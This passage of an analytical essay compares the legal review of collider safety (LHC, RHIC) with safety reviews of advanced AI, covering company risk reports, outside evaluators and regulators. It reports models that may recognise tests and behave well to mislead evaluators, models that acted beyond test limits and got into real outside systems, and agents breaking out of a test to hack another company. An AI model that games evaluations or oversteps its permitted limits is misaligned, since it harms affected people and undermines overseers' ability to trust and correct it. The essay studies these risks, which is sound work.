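Suppose Wagner had sued the right defendant and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the collider until a trial. American judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win against how badly the plaintiff needs protection in the meantime. Under the version of the test that Johnson uses, it is enough to raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips "sharply" the plaintiff's way. (The Supreme Court stated a stricter version in 2008, and Arvidsson reports that lower courts still disagree about how to apply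 it.)

The hardships are easy to weigh, because an injunction would idle thousands of people at CERN and delay discoveries for years, but refusing one might lead to the end of the Earth. The decision then depends on whether the questions are serious, and the hearing might take place only ten days after CERN received notice of it.

A judge could not settle the matter with ten days of reading. Ellis thought even well-educated physicists might not understand Giddings and Mangano's paper unless they had trained in particle physics. Johnson had much longer to study it than a judge would, and could follow much of the argument but could not say who was right.

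Judges normally rely on experts to help them assess scientific claims. But each side brings its own, and in this dispute, Johnson writes, the experts are "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". The Supreme Court's tests for screening scientific testimony, from the 1993 *Daubert* decision, don't help much either. One test is whether the theory can be tested, but confirming the critics' theory would destroy the Earth. Another is whether scientists generally accept it. They accepted CERN's theory and not the critics', but they belong to the community whose judgment the plaintiff is challenging.

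There was also no agreed probability to work with. When Ellis spoke to CERN staff in August 2008, an audience member remarked that he had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson's 2017 chapter, also reports that after Martin Rees put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, Ellis contacted Rees and obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

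A judge cannot calculate the expected loss without a probability, and the loss itself is just as hard to estimate. Treating it as infinite makes the calculation useless, as Posner's critics found, but finite values are not much better. Johnson values a year of life at $129,000, multiplies by six billion people and the five billion years the Sun has left, and gets about $4 × 10²⁴. He then points out that American common law awards nothing for death itself, so a quick end to the world might count as no loss.

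The 2017 chapter adds that a full risk assessment of an experiment may require the knowledge the experiment is supposed to produce. For example, how fast a stable black hole would grow depends on the number of dimensions, which physicists built the LHC partly to investigate.

### Examining the people and the process

Johnson takes accident investigations as a model. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that had punctured the heat shield. They could question managers and read documents, as courts routinely do. Johnson wants a court to do the same before an accident, under four headings. A judge could grant an injunction on any one of these or several together.

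Weak theoretical grounding is the possibility that the science itself is wrong, even if the reviewers applied it carefully. A judge cannot test a theory of gravity but can find out how old it is and how quickly new papers are changing it. Johnson lists in a table the arguments physicists gave against dangerous black holes in 1999, 2003 and 2008. He marks the first two as abandoned and puts question marks beside the third, leaving open whether it will be abandoned too. Ellis himself called the physics of microscopic black holes "a fast moving subject".

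The table makes the record look worse than it was, because the 2008 reviewers did not abandon the 2003 argument that black holes would evaporate. The only real reversal was in 2001, but it is still a good reason to distrust phrases like "for the foreseeable future".

Faulty scientific work means mistakes made within sound science. To assess the risk of these, the judge looks at how many assumptions the argument makes, where its data come from, and who has had both the skill and a reason to check it. Johnson observes that the astronomers who measured the white dwarfs did not know that anyone would base a safety case on their figures, and might have taken more care if they had. He also notes that Giddings and Mangano assumed a black hole would consume protons and neutrons but not electrons. He does not claim that this was a mistake, and since electrons supply less than a thousandth of the mass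 of ordinary matter, the assumption probably makes little difference. A judge who merely counted assumptions would give it the same weight as an important one.

Expert reviewers can miss simple things. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test. The director of Fermilab, which had built it, said that his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed "some very simple balance of forces", as had four engineering reviews. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* mentions this only as background, but it seems to be better evidence of reviewers' fallibility than most of what Johnson offers on that point. The mistake was in engineering, not in a safety review, but it got past several rounds of checking by people who wanted the machine to work.

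Credulity and neglect are honest errors that come from psychology or the habits of a group. Johnson relies on the psychologist Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, which is most likely in a close-knit group that hears little from outsiders and whose leaders already prefer one answer. The anthropologist Sharon Traweek had described particle physicists as a close-knit community inclined to discount outsiders. CERN's leaders had a preferred answer, since they had called the LHC an "overriding priority" in an agreement with the United States.

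Some of Johnson's evidence that dissent was unwelcome is weak. In his August 2008 talk, Ellis asked anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then laughed and reminded the audience that he was holding a laser pointer. This was probably just a joke. Francesco Calogero's acknowledgments are stronger evidence. When he published an article criticizing the RHIC reviews, he thanked several colleagues without naming them, to avoid associating them with his views.

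Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter, and he added that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate it. Even so, a reviewer who thinks the answer is obvious is not the best person to look for mistakes in it.

The concern about bias and influence is self-interest. Johnson asks how people would react if a drug company relied on a panel of five of its own employees to declare a drug safe. CERN employed four of the five members of its safety panel. Giddings, the outsider behind the key paper, was due to take up a visiting position at CERN. Defenders often reply that physicists love their children too. Johnson answers that nobody accuses them of wanting to destroy the world, only of perhaps tolerating a higher risk than other people would.

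He also argues that a physicist with private doubts has little to gain by objecting. A physicist whose objection is ignored will be ridiculed if the collider proves harmless, and will have little time to benefit from being right if it doesn't. If the objection succeeds, the experiment never runs, so nobody can show that the objection was justified. The only good outcome for the physicist is to have supported a collider that proves harmless. If this is right, the lack of protest from physicists is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

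A lawyer can check facts about people more easily than facts about black holes, but still has to check them. Johnson mistakenly writes that three of the four Brookhaven reviewers were experimental physicists who planned to work at RHIC. Two of the four, Jaffe and Wilczek, are theorists.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* adds two tests. The first is how simple the scientific argument is. No amount of bias would convince anyone that 2 + 2 = 5, but a long chain of reasoning leaves room for many small judgments biased in the same direction. The second is whether scientists trust experts as readily outside their own field. In one book, the physicist Lisa Randall called the risk from the LHC "essentially nonexistent" and was content to rely on experts, but when discussing the financial crisis she warned that experts can be shortsighted, have conflicts of interest and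 overlook unlikely events. Randall acknowledged the tension and did not know how to resolve it. The two positions may be consistent, because physicists have a much better record of prediction than economists, but a judge could fairly ask about them.

Johnson concludes that the record looks "unpromising for CERN". Yet he thinks the chance of disaster is very small and calls himself "agnostic" about whether a court should stop the machine. He leaves that decision to a judge who can order CERN to hand over documents and can question witnesses under oath. He does not say how much doubt would be enough to justify stopping it.

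### The four heads applied to the 2008 review

| Head | Reasons for doubt | Reasons for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak theoretical grounding | The theories with extra dimensions were recent and changing | The count of natural collisions does not depend on them |
| Faulty scientific work | The black-hole paper is long, with many assumptions, and takes five of its eight white dwarfs from one source | Referees and other physicists checked it, and its authors chose assumptions that counted against them |
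| Credulity and neglect | CERN wanted to start within months, and Ellis thought the answer obvious | The authors worked out what would happen if black holes did not evaporate |
| Bias and influence | Four of the five reviewers worked for CERN, and Giddings expected a post there | The data and calculations are public |

The review does worst under the last heading, and nothing in the right-hand column really makes up for that. It does better on the science. The count of cosmic-ray collisions is a simple multiplication that leaves little room for bias, so a judge could accept it as an answer to the fear of a vacuum bubble. The case against stable, neutral black holes is much longer and newer, so a judge could reasonably find a serious question there without believing that the LHC was dangerous.

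The judge could have acted on that finding without imposing a long shutdown, by forbidding collisions until physicists who neither held nor had been promised a position at CERN had redone the calculations. The electrical fault of September 2008 kept the collider out of action for more than a year, so an independent check during the repairs might have caused no further delay.

### Objections to the method

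The changes in CERN's safety arguments can count in its favour. Scientists are supposed to revise their conclusions when they learn something new, and CERN ordered new reviews when the old ones came into question. A laboratory that published one poor report and never re-examined it would have no changes on its record. It would be fairer to judge CERN by why each argument changed, and by whether the reviewers found the problem themselves or waited for a critic to point it out.

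A determined objector could also use these tests against almost any large experiment, because every big laboratory has a close-knit staff, a schedule and managers who want the project to go ahead. Johnson sees the danger that objectors could turn courts into "marionettes", but his four tests do little to prevent it, because he applies them mainly to the defendants. A court that applied them to both sides would also find plenty to doubt in the critics' work. Rössler's theory, for example, was at least as new as CERN's, and few physicists had any reason to check it.

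The German Constitutional Court's entry rule, which requires a coherent warning that addresses the evidence against it, would help here. If a court applied that rule first, Schröter's complaint would still fail, but one based on Plaga's paper might proceed to the four heads.

Some lawyers doubt that a judge can decide a scientific case this way. When Johnson first proposed the idea on a law blog, James Grimmelmann commented that an opinion in which the judge has given up on the science would be "profoundly unpersuasive". Ellis similarly objected that a court's job is "to get at the truth". Arvidsson answers that the judge is still looking for the truth, but by a different method. This is reasonable, since juries regularly decide whether to believe a witness whose work they could not do themselves. But juries usually hear other evidence too, and a judge who used only the four heads would learn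 how far to trust the reviewers without learning whether they were right.

The legal scholar Peterson, whose work Arvidsson discusses, would instead create a science court with judges able to weigh the competing theories. Posner had already warned that lawyers would argue endlessly over which cases belonged in such courts. The court would also need judges who understood particle physics but had no ties to particle physicists.

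### A general check on reliability

Arvidsson turns Johnson's four categories into a check that could apply to any human activity that might cause extinction. An outside reviewer would use them to decide whether a risk assessment is "not, at present, as reliable as it should be", without estimating the probability of disaster or choosing between rival theories. The categories about people matter mainly because they give reasons to doubt the work. For example, a conflict of interest makes reviewers more likely to notice only the evidence that suits them.

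A failed check would normally delay an experiment rather than ban it permanently. Arvidsson argues that the length of the delay should depend on how much is at stake. Since extinction would destroy a future that might last for millions of years, he thinks it could be reasonable to postpone some experiments for a century. During that time, a new theory would be either accepted or rejected, and more people could check the assessment for mistakes.

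The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström has pointed out that in any such check, however many mistakes reviewers find, there may always be another. Arvidsson answers that an assessment earns trust by surviving open scrutiny. But time helps only if somebody is looking, and few physicists would spend years checking the safety of an experiment that nobody was allowed to run. Paying for a year of work by the second team that Calogero suggested would probably achieve more than waiting a century, because that team's job would be to try to show that the danger is real.

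### Courts, agencies or a commission

Arvidsson considers giving the check to a court, a new international agency or an existing international organization. He prefers regulation by an independent agency to review by judges, drawing on Matthew Scherer's comparison of the two for artificial intelligence. An agency can hire specialists, start its own investigations and act before anyone sues. It can also weigh a technology's benefits for society as a whole. Judges mostly see what the parties choose to show them, and lawyers pick expert witnesses based on how well they will help the case.

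Johnson made the opposite case in a 2016 article, which Arvidsson examines at length. He argued that an agency should never have the last word on the safety of its own experiments, and that judges have the time and independence to reach a fair result. His two examples were RHIC and NASA's *Cassini* spacecraft, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics feared that an accident would scatter the plutonium through the atmosphere, and in 1997 they asked a court to stop the launch, but the judge refused.

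Arvidsson points out that the objectors lost in both of Johnson's examples, which does little to suggest that courts handle such disputes well. The examples show that a laboratory should not judge itself, but a separate agency would also solve that problem. Johnson preferred courts mainly because judges could begin at once, whereas he did not expect Congress to provide for outside review until a disaster forced it to. In 2014 he and Michael Baram called for a US commission to look at such experiments, apparently without result.

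Judges also face pressure. Another commenter on Johnson's blog posts noted that a judge who stopped the LHC would face heavy criticism, while one who let it run would face almost none. Johnson's physicist with private doubts is in much the same position. A regulator would have similar incentives, but a permanent staff that reviewed many experiments would have less at stake in any one decision.

Arvidsson seems right that an agency would do the review better, but Johnson is right that somebody has to be able to demand one when no agency exists. A court could order an independent review without conducting it. A laboratory could also adopt the four heads as rules for its own reviews. Euan MacDonald, a legal scholar who responded to Johnson's blog posts, thought such procedural guarantees might even help CERN by giving people more reason to believe its safety reports.

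## Attempting the same safety review for advanced AI

The fear that intelligent machines might take over is almost as old as the computer. AI Impacts quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that if such machines were possible, people should expect them to take control at some stage. Today the main worry about advanced AI (systems at or beyond the current frontier) is misalignment. A system much more capable than people might have goals that conflict with theirs, and might cause human extinction while trying to acquire resources or survive.

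AI companies now publish their own safety reviews. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a 186-page *Risk Report*. The report sets out the company's case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, which makes it fairly easy to compare with the collider reviews.

### Evidence from weaker systems

The collider reviewers' best evidence was that cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions in nature, at higher energies than any machine could reach. AI has no equivalent evidence because, as AI Impacts points out, nobody has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. The nearest substitute is the record of earlier models, which Anthropic cites in claiming that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its new ones.

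This is evidence, but it comes from less capable models. Collisions as energetic as the LHC's had already happened in nature, whereas a new AI model is often more capable than every model before it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

CERN also used results from RHIC, a weaker collider, to argue that the LHC was unlikely to make strangelets. But physicists had a theory that predicted how the risk would change with energy, and the first lead collisions could test it. AI researchers have no such theory. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, and they cannot calculate from the training how it will behave in a new situation. AI Impacts notes that there is also no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction.

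METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. This finding is based on METR's tests of publicly available models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Assuming the worst

Giddings and Mangano supposed that black holes did not evaporate and worked out what would follow. In part of its safety argument, Anthropic similarly supposes that a model is misaligned and asks whether the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. These safeguards include monitoring what models do, limiting which systems they can reach, and reviewing changes to code.

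The hardest case is a model with undetected, severely bad goals that affect its behaviour everywhere. For this case, Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The physicists' fallback argument was much stronger. Even if the collider made a stable black hole, it would grow too slowly to matter, because otherwise others like it would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

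Physics also limited how fast a black hole could grow. Nobody can calculate a similar limit on the harm an AI system might do if it were more capable than the people watching it. For now, a company can argue that its models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever their goals, and Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Limited capability is probably the best argument available for the safety of today's models, but that argument gets weaker as models improve.

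### Four arguments with a shared weakness

Anthropic's main argument is that this kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in the first place, and it gives four reasons. It considers experience with earlier models and tests of the finished models strong enough to make hidden misalignment "unlikely". It considers the other two reasons, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and the particular training the new models received, only strong enough to make it "somewhat unlikely".

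As with the collider arguments, the four lines of evidence provide much more assurance together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is severely misaligned and each line of evidence has a one-in-five chance of missing the problem. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is one in 625. But if there is a one-in-20 chance that the model recognizes when it is being tested and behaves well enough to mislead all four, the chance that they all miss it is at least one in 20.

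Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may realize they are being tested more often than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better in safety tests than an earlier one. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have known they were being evaluated. Collider physicists did not have this problem because black holes do not change their behavior when they are studied.

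### What the experts believe

All 20 members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee endorsed the LHC safety review, but AI researchers are far from agreeing about the risks of advanced AI. In a 2022 survey that AI Impacts cites, the median answer was a 5 to 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. A follow-up survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 again had medians of 5% and 10%.

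One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked only about cases where this outcome resulted from people's inability to control AI systems, and the median answer was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because the first question includes every case the second covers. Different respondents answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that these estimates are not very precise.

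The Forecasting Research Institute found a larger gap in a 2022 tournament. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly converged. All of these estimates are older than today's models.

Individual estimates vary even more. In estimates that AI Impacts cites, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI built with current techniques would be "roughly certain to kill everybody", Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the risk at 10 to 20%, and two self-described optimists put it at about 1%. AI Impacts also found one computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, who named a risk he would accept. He wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2% if people would learn the answers to humanity's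 greatest questions in return. A 2% risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths and is thousands of times the limit Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb.

The survey respondents were also estimating the risk from all future AI, whereas CERN's committee reviewed the safety of one machine. A researcher could, without contradiction, put the total risk at 10% and the risk from this year's models at almost nothing.

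### What the companies report

The risk reports do address particular models, but they rate the risk in words. In February 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk that its models might sabotage important work "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated a new model's risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August report raised the rating to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

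A month later, Anthropic kept the new rating in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and explained that the change in rating reflected its "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. (A system card is the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and the company's own safety tests.) Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again rated the risk as low. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new card mainly records changes since the previous assessment.

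Raising a risk rating because of greater uncertainty is sensible, and CERN's reviewers did not go that far when they wrote of "no conceivable danger". But nobody can compare a "low" rating with an acceptable level of risk without knowing whether "low" means one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

The incidents also show how a review can miss something. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had got into real outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out a set of records. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. When Anthropic called the risk "very low" in February, it did not know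 about the January incident.

### What outside reviewers could see

Any physicist could check the calculations published in the collider reviews, but outside reviewers of AI depend much more on what the company lets them see and publish.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In May it examined the February report's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, because its own tests and later experience indicated that the model could not automate research, but it found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

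METR published separate reviews of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything from it.

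The other review was part of a much deeper investigation. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR received internal training data and test scores for unreleased models between August and October, and interviewed researchers. It neither requested nor received the models themselves. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Faster progress matters for safety partly because it leaves less time to examine each model before the next one.

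METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, concluding from METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

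The public had less information. According to Brinsa, the public August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a real concern, and one CERN never had, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment.

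The UK AI Security Institute could run Claude Mythos 5 itself. While testing the model's cyber abilities with some safeguards off, the institute found that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the limits of the test, affecting real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An outside body found and published a problem that the developer then had to explain, as the critics of the colliders had wanted.

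| Outside check | What the reviewers saw | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, May 2026 | The February report and some private material | One section of the report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | The internal August report | No other evidence; Anthropic held a veto |
| METR, November 2026 | Private data and staff interviews | No use of unreleased models; much of the evidence redacted |
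| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | The behaviour of a model it ran itself | One type of task, and a model may act differently in tests |

Google, Meta and OpenAI have also admitted outside reviewers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study that they and Anthropic joined early in 2026, on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. The August report also includes a review by Claude of the report's own misalignment assessment, but that review is hard to count as independent.

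### If the report is wrong

Ord and colleagues' formula adds the risk of disaster if a safety argument is sound to the risk if it is unsound, weighting each risk by the probability of that case. No AI company supplies the numbers the formula needs, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose a report calls the risk "low," meaning a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone if its argument is sound, and the argument has a 90% chance of being sound. The table shows how the total changes with the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, for a population of eight billion.

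| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Total chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in a million | 8,000 |
| One in 1,000 | About one in 10,000 | About 800,000 |
| One in 100 | About one in 1,000 | About 8 million |

As in the LHC example, nearly all the risk in the last two rows comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so a lower figure from the company would barely change the totals. The totals would fall if the argument were more reliable, or if there were separate reasons to think a disaster is unlikely even if the argument fails.

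In METR's review of the February report, the company's argument was inadequate, but its conclusion was still right for a separate reason, which was that the model could not do the dangerous work. The LHC was in a similar position in 2001, after the Brookhaven committee's claim about black holes failed. For AI, however, the main separate reason is that the models cannot yet do enough harm, and companies are working hard to make them more capable.

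People who disagree about AI risk will therefore choose different rows. Someone who thinks catastrophic misalignment is far-fetched will choose the first row, even if the report is badly argued. Surveys cannot settle the choice because their questions cover all future AI, and a better risk report cannot settle it because each row describes what happens if the report is wrong.

### Two uses of the collider comparison

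Some sceptics see the fear of AI as another doomsday scare about a new technology, and the LHC is a convenient precedent for them. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, calls the objection to the collider "almost laughable", but thinks it raises a serious question about how probable the end of humanity must be to outweigh an activity's benefits. Leben then compares the objection with warnings about AI from public figures such as Elon Musk.

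The record of false alarms about technology is a reason to be careful about new alarms. But the collider scare failed because physicists had evidence from cosmic rays and old stars, and a well-tested theory. Nobody has the equivalents for AI.

A better argument for scepticism comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can calculate a probability from how often similar events have happened, or from a theory of how the event would come about. Human extinction by AI has no suitable precedent, and no theory of it is good enough to yield a number. Forecasters are left with subjective judgment, and nobody can check whether a person is good at judging the probability of events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense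 across a wide range of estimates and would still help if the risk were negligible.

They seem right that the numbers are poor. But that is as much a reason to doubt the reassuring numbers as the alarming ones, so it doesn't support the view that the risk is low enough to ignore.

The philosopher Huw Price uses uncertainty in roughly the opposite way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it needs to be before people have to take it seriously. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today" and described warnings about extinction as fearmongering. Because wrongly dismissing the danger could kill everyone, Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who would dismiss it. Price adds that nobody has to choose between present and future risks, because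 good AI regulation has to deal with both.

Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. This limit is stricter than Compton's but far looser than Kent's.

One objection to this rule, as to Ord and colleagues' method, is that it could forbid almost anything. Price grants that any practical answer has to depend on how expert the people raising the alarm are. He thinks the objection hardly matters for AI, because leading researchers are among those worried and the probabilities they claim are "very far from tiny". The same test would have favoured CERN in 2008, since hardly any physicists shared the critics' fears. It therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though both involve a new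 technology and fears about the end of the world.

Price does not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, though, because a claimed probability of 10% isn't more reliable just because it is large. Price's argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody can currently show the probability to be as low as one in ten million. That claim is debatable for today's models, but it seems clearly true for systems well beyond human ability.

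### A Compton constant for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the risks of their work, as he believed the builders of the atomic bomb had done. He and three MIT students defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. A Guardian report from that May, preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million, but Pearl Buck had reported three in one million.

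The MIT group modelled control as a contest in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. They gave each side a rating like a chess player's, measured how often the supervisor won in four games, and extrapolated. When the stronger AI was rated 400 points higher, the best supervision strategies succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% in the other three. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of such a system at about 90%, according to PC Gamer.

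Tegmark is right that a company should have to say more than "we feel good about it". A published calculation would at least show its assumptions, and critics could challenge them one by one, as Kent did with the RHIC papers. But a debating game is very different from controlling a system more capable than any person, so the 90% estimate depends heavily on whether the model applies to such a system. The name "Compton constant" is also unfortunate, since Bethe said Compton made up the original number.

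Tegmark also wanted several companies to agree on one method, which would make their results comparable and put political pressure on them to act. But a mistake in a shared method would affect every company's result. Separate teams using different methods, much as Calogero suggested for the colliders, would be more likely to find it.

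## Finding who may authorize the risk from advanced AI

Even with a reliable estimate of the risk from advanced AI, somebody would need the authority to act on it. At CERN, a council of states could refuse a new machine. No comparable body in the United States or Europe has to approve an AI system before a company trains it. The heads of a few private companies therefore decide whether to go ahead, and governments can step in only at certain points.

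### Who decides now

The leading AI companies wrote their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will test a model and what safeguards it needs, and they apply these rules to themselves. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, and tested it for a week instead of for months. It also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. These are one side's claims, many taken from press reports, but the state also quotes OpenAI's own preparedness team as admitting that the testing was "squeezed".

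OpenAI did have a body that could overrule its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023 the board of its parent nonprofit dismissed him, having concluded that he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and four days later he was back in charge with a new board. The directors' formal power to remove him was not enough to keep him out. A director-general of CERN could hardly have used a similar threat, because the collider could not be moved to a competitor.

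The European Commission has the strongest outside powers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mainly cover what companies sell in Europe. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers testing, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out and hacked another company in July. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may soon show how far its powers go.

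The United States has no licensing system for advanced AI. In November, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid the risk instead of choosing someone to authorize it. Congress has not passed the bill. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

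| | The LHC | A new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The CERN Council, by a vote of member states | The company's management |
| Who pays | Governments | Investors and customers |
| What the public can read | The full safety calculations | Risk reports, some with redactions |
| What a delay costs the builder | Later discoveries | Possibly its lead over competitors |
| Who outside can intervene | The member states | The European Commission within its market; courts |

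The table is a little too favorable to CERN, because its Council approved the LHC before anyone had reviewed the exotic dangers and never voted on whether the risk was acceptable. But the member states could have withheld the money.

Public money also helped in an earlier case that AI Impacts describes. In 1974 a committee of American biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and they did. A conference the next year allowed most of the work to resume under guidelines, and the US National Institutes of Health then made following them a condition of its grants. In 2023 prominent AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a similar pause, but no pause followed. A company that raises its money from private investors has no public funder that could impose one.

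Price also contrasts AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA and its contractor failed, but everyone knew whose job it was to decide. Price wrote in 2023 that no institutions yet had that job for AI, and that until some did, the responsibility fell on anyone with influence over the debate, including scientific journals. The Commission's new powers fill part of this gap in Europe.

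### The dismissals at OpenAI

If companies make the decision, it matters a lot whether their own safety staff can speak freely. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had done.

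The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July hack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing any material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the firings would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

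Outsiders can't tell who is right until OpenAI says what information was involved. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling a reviewer something important. Either way, the dismissals could make outside review harder. METR depends on what employees tell it, and OpenAI's remaining employees now know they can lose their jobs over how they talk to METR, but they don't know exactly what is prohibited.

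Price says hospital managers should not be able to override their consultants on critical care, however annoying they find them. A similar rule would be useful at AI companies, but none seems to have given its safety staff that protection.

Connor Leahy, who runs the US branch of the campaign group ControlAI, goes much further. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, he dismisses the companies' risk ratings as marketing and calls on governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, like building a nuclear bomb. His dismissal of the ratings seems too sweeping, because Anthropic raised its own risk rating in August, and a company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to do that.

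### An American lawsuit against an AI company

An objector could ask a US court to stop a company from training its next model because the model might cause human extinction. This section's answers about such a case are mostly inferences from the collider rulings, and a judge might well reach different ones.

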